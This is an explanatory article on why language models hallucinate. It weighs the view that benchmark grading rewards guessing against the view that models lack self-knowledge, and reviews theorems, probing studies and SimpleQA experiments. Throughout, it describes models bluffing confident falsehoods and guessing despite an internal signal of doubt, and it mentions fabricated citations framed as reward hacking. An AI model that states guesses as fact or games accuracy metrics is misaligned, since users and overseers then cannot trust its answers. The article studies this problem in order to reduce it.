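# Why language models hallucinate: missing self-knowledge or incentives to guess

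## The two explanations and what each predicts

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and an OpenAI researcher, and told it to reply with a day and month "if you know". Over three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test from November 2025, in which the same group asked three newer chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each chatbot invented a different answer, and none said it did not know.

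According to the incentive explanation, models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing, even when they have a usable internal sign of uncertainty. According to the self-knowledge explanation, they guess because they cannot tell which of their answers are right. A developer trying to build an honest model who accepts the first explanation will change what models are rewarded for, while one who accepts the second will suspect that new rewards mostly make models answer fewer questions.

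### How models are made, and the terms for their errors

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network predicts the next word across a huge body of text, and training adjusts it to make the actual next word more probable. This produces a base model. OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), stresses that no label marks any sentence in that text as true or false. The network learns what fluent text looks like, and Kalai and his co-authors prove that this stage leads to some false statements even if the text contains no errors. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human preferences or rewards. Post-training removes many errors, and the two explanations differ over why it leaves so many confident fabrications.

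A hallucination is a plausible false statement given as fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The word is also used for slips in reasoning, departures from a source text, and answers that openly express doubt. It is useful to limit the term to statements given as fact, because a wrong date offered as a guess at least gives the reader a reason to check it.

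A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions a model attempts, and attempted accuracy is the share of those attempts that are correct. Neither figure means much alone, because a model that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the rest has perfect attempted accuracy but is useless.

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 assigned to an answer. Researchers get it from the probability the model assigns to its own words, by asking the model how sure it is, or by training a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the answer is wrong, from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute to produce each word.

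Confidence can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence, so a well-calibrated model gets 60% of the answers it gives at 0.6 right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and gets 60% of them right. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The table compares it (A) with an invented model B, which also gets 60 questions out of 100 right.

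| Model | Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 0.90 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| B | 0.15 | 40 | 6 | 34 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Researchers compare their discrimination using AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes as a bet. You draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, counting each tie as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Model A scores 0.5 because every pair ties. For model B, the right answer comes from the high-confidence group 90% of the time and the wrong answer from the low-confidence group 85% of the time, so you win 76.5% of draws. Another 22% are ties, which brings the AUROC to 0.875.

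If both models abstain whenever their confidence is below 0.7, Model A abstains on everything. Model B attempts 60 questions and gets 54 right, which is 60% coverage and 90% accuracy on the questions it attempts. By abstaining on the other 40, it gives up 6 right answers and avoids 34 wrong ones.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A model that gave 0.99 confidence to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but its AUROC would still be 1.0, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Developers could correct its confidences by rescaling them on a set of practice questions. Rescaling can't make model A's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so the dispute between the two explanations is mostly about discrimination.

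### The case for each explanation

The incentive explanation is that models guess because the tests developers use reward guessing. Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and his co-authors compare the model to a student in an exam who has nothing to lose by guessing. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none. Because developers choose data and training methods partly by such scores, the 2026 article concludes that models are "always in exam mode". On this account, DeepSeek-V3 could contain a clear sign that its date was a guess and still give the date.

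The incentive explanation requires a model to have some sign of when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI argues that this should take little computation, because being calibrated generally takes much less than being accurate. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out how far its knowledge goes. If the explanation is right, the remedy is to change the main benchmarks so that a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention, and to state the scoring in the question. Kalai and his co-authors think that adding more specialist hallucination tests would not be enough while the well-known benchmarks still reward guesses.

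Yona and colleagues favor the self-knowledge explanation, arguing that models have become more factual mainly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that models may lack the discrimination to do this well, citing published AUROC values that mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Their distinction between calibration and discrimination also weakens the Māori argument, because a model can easily learn that 40% of its answers on some topic are wrong without learning which 40%. If so, a developer who wants almost no errors must also give up many right answers, and few developers will. Yona and colleagues recommend that developers keep adding knowledge and also train models to express doubt in line with their internal state, so that they present unsure answers as hypotheses.

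Kalai and his co-authors accept that models lack many facts, and Yona and colleagues accept that commercial pressure favours answering. The two groups disagree over how much a model could improve with better incentives but no better self-knowledge.

### Three situations that look the same from outside

A model in any of three conditions can give a confident wrong date, and a user can't tell from the answer which condition the model is in.

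One possibility is that nothing in the model's activations distinguishes a birthday it learned from one it makes up. Rewarding abstention would then help little, because the model could only abstain more often on correct and incorrect answers alike.

Another possibility is an unused signal, where the activations do differ but the difference has no effect on the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) helps clarify this by separating a model's confidence from the rule that turns confidence into a decision to answer or abstain. The researchers gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the confidence in each choice, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also added a "high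 confidence" pattern to the activations, which reduced abstention, while adding the opposite pattern increased it.

So at least some models have a signal that affects their decisions under favorable conditions. The questions were multiple-choice, and the prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option. An open question in a chat window has neither feature. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. That rate could reflect either a missing signal or a very permissive rule for when to answer.

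The last possibility is a misdirected signal, one that varies inside the model and affects its answer but tracks a property that is only correlated with being right. Yona and colleagues worry that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without drawing on its own state. Such a model would decline to give an obscure professor's birthday but would invent a celebrity's if it hadn't learned it. It would still score well on ordinary tests, since models have usually learned more about famous people. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a confidence score that depended only on the difficulty of each question, and not on the answer, reached perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83.

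The incentive explanation applies when a model has a signal of its own uncertainty but doesn't use it. The self-knowledge explanation applies when that signal is missing or misleading. The two can explain different errors in the same model, as they do for model B. Under binary grading, model B scores highest by answering all 100 questions, which earns 60 points, while abstaining on the doubtful 40 would earn 54. It therefore makes 40 false statements despite having a good signal. A grading rule that penalized errors would remove the 34 it made at low confidence. The 6 it made at 0.9 confidence would remain under all but the harshest rules, because the model was confident enough to justify answering.

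Kim and colleagues found a related split in real models. They reworded each question that a model got wrong, without adding hints, and checked whether any version produced the right answer. If one did, the model contained the fact, and the correction methods they tried worked far better on these errors than on those that persisted through every rewording. This supports the idea of mixed causes only indirectly, because the test shows whether a model can produce a fact, not whether it registers doubt about it.

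### Predictions for four kinds of test

Naboulsi (2026) argues in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that separating the explanations requires an experiment that holds a model's knowledge fixed and varies what it gains by answering. If models err only because they cannot produce a fact, errors should depend only on how hard the fact is to produce.

The easiest such experiment is to tell the model how it will be scored. If the incentive explanation is right, a model told that errors are penalized should abstain more, mainly on questions it would have gotten wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it attempts should rise. If the self-knowledge explanation is right, the model may also abstain more, but it will discard right answers along with wrong ones, and its accuracy on attempted questions will hardly change. More abstention is therefore weak evidence by itself. When Kalai and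 his co-authors ran this test for the 2026 article, four leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at the higher penalties all four would have scored better by never answering. Models can evidently respond somewhat to incentives and still be quite overconfident.

Probing a model's internal states tests the claim about signals more directly. If the incentive explanation is right, a probe should detect many errors that the model states without hedging, and its AUROC should be well above that of the model's stated confidence. If models lack self-knowledge, probes should do only moderately well and should fail on kinds of questions they were not trained on. Neither result would be conclusive, because a probe could succeed by recognising hard questions or fail because it is a poor probe. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that models do encode the truth and that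 better methods would extract it.

Results from changing the rewards in training are the easiest to misread, because both explanations predict that a model rewarded for "I don't know" will make fewer false statements. They differ on how many right answers the model will lose. If it already had a signal it wasn't using, training should teach it to act on that signal, and errors should fall steeply while most right answers survive. If there was little signal to use, the model will lose right answers for each error it avoids. For a fair comparison, Yona and colleagues propose fixing the error rate and checking whether the new method keeps more right answers than the old model would have kept with a stricter cut-off. Rewards might also sharpen the signal itself, which would appear as a higher AUROC and be the best outcome for honesty, though neither explanation predicts it.

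The remaining test is to ask the model, after it has answered, whether it was right. If a truthful verdict is not penalized, the incentive explanation predicts that the model will reject its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. The self-knowledge explanation predicts that it will endorse both. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, ran a similar test on four small open models, which had to state their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. At the first wrong step, average confidence that the work was on track was still between 95.1% and 99.9%, and the AUROC of stated confidence lay between 0.50 and 0.56. The models could, however, act on low confidence when it was inserted into their work. When Theron replaced the number at the wrong step with 10%, the models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage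 points more often than when the number was 95%. The same edit at correct steps made them abandon sound reasoning and reduced their success by up to 22.8 points.

These results favour the self-knowledge explanation, with some reservations. The errors came from faulty reasoning rather than missing facts, the largest model had 14.7 billion parameters, and Theron asked for confidence while the models worked, not afterwards. Stated confidence may also contain less information than the activations. Kumaran and colleagues decoded their models' activations just before the answer and found more information about confidence there than in either the stated confidence or the answer probabilities. A model that states high confidence in its own errors may therefore still contain a signal that a probe could read.

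## How learning from text alone produces false statements

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, and it isn't obvious why imitating true text should lead to falsehoods. A model could avoid false statements by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting memorized passages, but it would then be poor at the task of pretraining, which is to assign realistic probabilities to text it has not seen. The proof by Kalai and colleagues therefore has to concern models that do this task well.

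### From generating text to judging it

The proof starts with a set of plausible texts, some valid and some erroneous, and a test that Kalai and colleagues call "Is It Valid?". Half the test items are valid texts from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors picked at random with equal probability. A classifier has to label each item valid or erroneous.

Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the rule labels a date valid if the model gives it more than a 1 in 364 chance. The theorem then sets a minimum for how often the model generates errors:

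error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ erroneous responses) − calibration gap

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half the test. Suppose the rule labels a wrong date as valid. It does this only if the model generates that date more than 1/364 of the time, which is the threshold, but the date makes up 1/728 of the test items for its question. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

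The rule can also label a valid text as an error because the model gives it a very low probability. Such texts make up some share of real writing, and a model that matches real writing in its overall proportions must produce low-probability texts at about the same rate. Most of these will be errors, because the valid ones are few and each has a probability below the threshold. The ratio in the formula allows for the small part that is valid. It is about 1/364 for birthdays, but it is 1 for true-or-false questions, which makes the bound useless for them. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

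The calibration gap is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. This sense of calibration is narrower than the usual one, because it compares how often a model would produce certain texts with how often people write them.

Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 70 people out of 100, and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability for the other 30. The rule labels every date correctly for the first 70. Every date for the other 30 falls just below the threshold, so the rule rejects the right date along with the wrong ones and mislabels half the test items about those people. The misclassification rate is 15% overall, and the calibration gap is zero. The bound is therefore 29.7%. The model's actual error rate is 29.9%, since it guesses an unknown birthday correctly 1 time in 365.

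### Why pretraining keeps the calibration gap small

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to text that people wrote. If a model puts too little probability on the texts above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities up slightly, and the rest down to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the calibration gap is exactly the rate at which this rescaling changes the loss. If training has reached a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make this one, the gap must be close to zero.

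This requirement is weak because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would meet it perfectly. The argument also doesn't depend on the model predicting one word at a time, or on any particular network design.

Since errors in generation follow from errors in classification, the usual causes of misclassification should predict which falsehoods appear. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so base models rarely misspell. Counting letters also follows a rule, but a model can represent the problem badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. They attribute the errors to models processing words in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word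 out and correctly counted one D. Birthdays follow no pattern, so reasoning can't recover one that the training text never mentioned.

### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample is missing, such as the birthdays absent from the training text, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The probability that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only ones of their species in the net, the next has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

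*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this estimate to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other text. One example is a post saying that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the similar statements it generates. Kalai and colleagues later derived this result from the validity bound and extended it to questions and abstentions. They call the share of facts that appear exactly once the singleton rate.

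"Why Language Models Hallucinate" analyzes questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random so that no answer gives a clue to another. For each question that appears in the training text, the text gives either the correct answer or an abstention such as "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, the paper expects a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The share that appears once is an estimate of how often a question will concern a birthday that never appeared. The model may have memorized the birthdays that appeared once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

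"At least 20%" is also an approximation. The theorem subtracts the calibration gap, a small term that depends on the number of possible wrong dates, and a sampling term that shrinks slowly as the data grows. With a calibration gap of zero, a 20% singleton rate and 100 million training examples, the paper's formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. With one million examples, the minimum falls below 8%. The bound can't be much higher than the singleton rate, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate.

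The theorem holds even if the training text contains many abstentions. A model could learn to say "I don't know" by imitating them, but it would learn to say it as often as the writers did, and the writers lacked different facts from those the model lacks.

The singleton theorem explains little about errors on facts that training text repeats. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles should also have a low rate, since authors, journals and indexes all list them, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala had already pointed to limited model capacity for the same reason. The singleton theorem therefore does not account for invented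 references, although the more general validity bound still can.

### Testing the relation in small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

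The direction of the result fits the theory. At the highest singleton rates, the bound allows a hallucination rate as low as 50% only because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns treated the inequality as a guide and did not check it directly, because the size of each effect varied considerably between models and datasets. Their work therefore supports the general shape of the relationship, which Kalai and colleagues say it "largely corroborates". The test was also not fully independent, since Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the journal lists reviewers whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.

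The other experiment deliberately made calibration worse by training four small, older language models on invented biographies and repeating some of the examples many times. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same as before the repetition. A model trained without the repetition kept getting more accurate but hallucinated more. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

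This supports the theory's claim that a model can produce fewer falsehoods by becoming less calibrated, but the gain has little to do with honesty. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by shifting probability toward facts the model has learned well, so it generates fewer doubtful ones. That helps when the model is free to choose what to write about, but when a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, the model needs some way to decline.

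### A missing fact and an unnoticed gap

Kalai and colleagues summarize their argument as the claim that hallucinations arise when a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts. This claim differs from the self-knowledge explanation, though the two can sound alike. In the example of 100 birthdays, the model could not tell the right date from the wrong ones for 30 people. Its probabilities still showed exactly which 30 birthdays it lacked, because no date stood out for any of them. The bound applies in full to this model, even though abstaining whenever no date stands out would remove all its errors.

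Now suppose another model gives 70% probability to a single date for each of the 100 people and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the other dates. Its preferred date is right for 70 people and wrong for 30. Its calibration gap is also zero and the bound is again about 30%, but its error rate is 51%. Like model A, which gave every answer a confidence of 0.6, it has no discrimination and could not abstain selectively. The theorem holds whether a model has a perfect signal of its own ignorance or none at all.

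Some studies report that models "know" when they are hallucinating. Kalai and Vempala consider these findings consistent with their theorem, since even an ideal model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text. The theorem is therefore compatible with the incentive explanation, but it gives no evidence that real models can detect their own hallucinations, as that explanation requires.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

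Kalai and Vempala warn that their result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* does not mean hallucination is inevitable, though the title has encouraged that reading. Kalai and colleagues restrict the claim of inevitability to base models. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with these.

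In the birthday example, if the model with the clear signal abstains on the 30 birthdays it doesn't know, its error rate falls to zero. But real text states those birthdays, so the model no longer matches it, and the calibration gap grows from zero to 30 percentage points. The bound still holds, but it no longer implies any errors. Abstaining this way departs from the goal of pretraining, so the theory leaves the remedy to later training.

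*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the much broader claim that no computable language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. The proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists every model and every possible question in order, then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. In a variation, each correct answer differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

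The conclusion follows, but from a definition of hallucination much wider than a plausible falsehood stated as fact. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output per question and count any mismatch as a hallucination, so an honest "I don't know" counts whenever the correct output is something else. The proof also chooses the correct answers specifically to make the models on the list fail, and real birthdays are not chosen that way. The result limits a model's ability to answer every possible question correctly, but gives little reason to think that a model must answer when it doesn't know.

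Even if one accepts the definition, the impossibility proof doesn't show that errors must be common. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of ever coming up. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable learning method, the probability of error can be made as small as one likes, even though the model still gets infinitely many questions wrong. This result does little for birthdays missing from the training data, because it assumes that the data is sufficient.

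### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

If a model must become less calibrated to produce fewer falsehoods, later training should show some loss of calibration. Two of the papers reprint plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their model, in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

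The plots are weaker evidence than that suggests. Kalai and Vempala note that they measure calibration on a multiple-choice test, not the kind of calibration their theorem concerns. The possible answers were A, B, C or D, so the model could not abstain instead of guessing. The plots show that post-training can substantially change how a model's probabilities relate to its accuracy, but they cannot show whether GPT-4's discrimination also got worse.

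Kalai and colleagues report that most models on a leaderboard they consulted in June 2025 had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The figure covers only finished models, not the corresponding base models, so it can't show how much of the error came from post-training. Kalai and colleagues also caution against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that always answered wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

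## How accuracy grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when asked for birthdays it never learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers choose between models, and between training methods, using tests on which abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing. The mathematics is short and hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much developers and models respond to the incentive.

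### Why abstaining never pays

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under binary grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes. Abstaining earns 0, while a guess has an expected score equal to the test-taker's probability that it is right. The list of plausible answers is finite and includes at least one correct answer, so these probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be above 0.

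The proof applies whether a test-taker has perfect self-knowledge or none. Either way, it should answer every question, and binary grading gives it no extra credit for being able to point out its own guesses. A vague but true answer also earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2025 preprint that a test-taker asked for a date will therefore bluff with "September 30" instead of answering "Sometime in autumn".

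The proof that guessing earns the best expected score applies only when a question has a correct answer other than "I don't know". Some tests deliberately include questions without one. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA asks which of two people seen fleeing an explosion planted the bomb, and the correct choice is that nobody can tell. The proof is also only about test scores. A chatbot answering a user has no score to maximize, so it will guess in conversation only if training has taught it to guess.

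### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − L × (1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score for answering is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call L ÷ (1 + L) the correctness threshold, t. The table applies it to an answer that a model has a 30% chance of getting right.

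| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | Abstain |

Abstaining is the better choice here if the penalty is above about 0.43. A model that is 95% sure should answer at all four penalties.

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worse than abstaining, because its expected score is only 0.3. The two scales rank every strategy identically, because subtracting t from a score on this scale and dividing by 1 − t converts it to the other. For the 30% guess, (0.3 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 gives the −1.8 in the table. Kalai and colleagues used the abstention reward in their main experiment because they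 found it easier to explain.

Penalizing errors is an old idea, which they trace to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the model is given only the question, so the penalty can change which model ranks first, but a model can't use it to decide how cautiously to answer.

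With an open rubric, the examiner also doesn't have to decide how serious each error is. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while overstating an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. OpenAI's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but doesn't give them numerical scores. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts one point per error, which implies a 50% threshold. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than the usual threshold of zero, though not right for every use.

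### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests, while SWE-bench, which consists of software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam each report a single test. Nine of the ten benchmarks on these leaderboards use binary grading with no credit for abstaining. The nine include multiple-choice science exams, mathematics competitions, reasoning puzzles and a test of following instructions.

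The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, Kalai and colleagues think "I don't know" might score a 3 or 4 because it fails to help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could score a 5 or 6. They base this on the grading instructions, not on measured scores.

Nine out of ten probably overstates how many tests reward factual bluffing. A failed software patch is an error but not clearly a false statement presented as fact, and there is little reason to abstain when asked to write 300 words without commas. The sample is also small. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know", and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Still, developers advertise these scores. Google and OpenAI have both published results on SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and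 the science exam GPQA.

How developers report a test's results can matter more than how the test was designed. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper that introduced it, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), describes an ideal model as one that doesn't attempt questions it isn't confident about. But developers often report only accuracy, as Google did when it announced Gemini 3. The choice of figure can change which model ranks first. In the April 2026 results for AA-Omniscience, a newer test that penalizes errors, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first overall.

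### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA also provides the clearest example of accuracy favoring the less reliable model. In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues compare o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini. They later reran both models for the 2026 article, once with the plain question and once with an instruction to always guess because errors carried no penalty.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
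|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI's summary | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Re-run, plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Re-run, plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Re-run, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Re-run, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The two sets of figures differ, but in both, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini and makes at least about three times as many errors. A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini first. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. GPT-5-mini had scored lower without that instruction partly because it was holding back guesses.

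The re-run also gives some evidence about self-knowledge. On the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got about 43% of its attempts right. When told to guess, it attempted another 61.7% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. If its answers to the other questions stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right, so its abstentions were far from random.

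This supports the incentive explanation for GPT-5-mini. It had a useful signal, and changing the instruction was enough to stop it acting on that signal. We can conclude less about o4-mini from this comparison, because neither version of the test warned it that it would lose points for errors. It may have had a similar signal and never used it, or had no such signal. GPT-5-mini's signal was imperfect, since 43% of its attempts were right and it would have scored below zero with a one-point penalty for each error.

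### The experiment with four models

The main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using default settings. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The replication instructions, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5, so it is unclear which of the two produced the "GPT-5" scores.

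The method they tested is a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it replies "I don't know". The idea is that a model that has learned a birthday will usually repeat it, while one that is guessing will often produce two different dates.

In the closed-rubric condition, the models saw only the question. In the open-rubric condition, they were also told the reward for abstaining, set at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. These correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The table gives average scores per question for the two lowest penalties.

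| Model | Consistency check | Closed, penalty 0 | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, penalty 0 | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
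| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The closed-rubric score at penalty 0 is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowered it by 3 to 13 points for every model. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check. Under the open rubric, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties.

The gain at penalty 0 came from a different method. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues had each model choose the better of its two answers instead. A developer could do the same to raise accuracy on a closed-rubric test. The result shows that a system told the scoring rule can adapt to it, but doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

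Because the closed-rubric answers were the same at both penalties, the gap between the two scores equals the error rate. Without the check, the error rate was about 28% for Gemini 3 Pro, 44% for GPT-5, 47% for Grok 4 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. The check removed roughly two-thirds of the errors for the first three models but only a third for Claude. Claude was already declining about a third of the questions unprompted, so it may already have avoided the errors that were easiest to catch.

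### Habit or poor self-knowledge

In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Stating a penalty of 1 also improved every model's score at that penalty, most of all Grok 4's, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Guessing is therefore partly a default that an instruction can change, as the incentive explanation predicts.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, even though the question specified when an answer was worth giving.

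Poor discrimination alone can't produce negative scores. A well-calibrated model that followed the rule would answer only when its expected score was above zero, so over thousands of questions it shouldn't finish below zero. Even a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 would abstain on everything at a threshold of 0.75 and score exactly zero. The negative scores mean that the models were too confident in their answers or answered despite doubting them.

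Those two failures call for different remedies. If a model doubts an answer and gives it anyway, the problem is a trained habit, and better incentives should help. If it is 95% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, it can follow the rule and still lose points. Rescaling its confidence would fix that, provided its confidence still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues measured only scores and abstentions. Telling the two failures apart would require recording each model's confidence separately from its decision to answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions.

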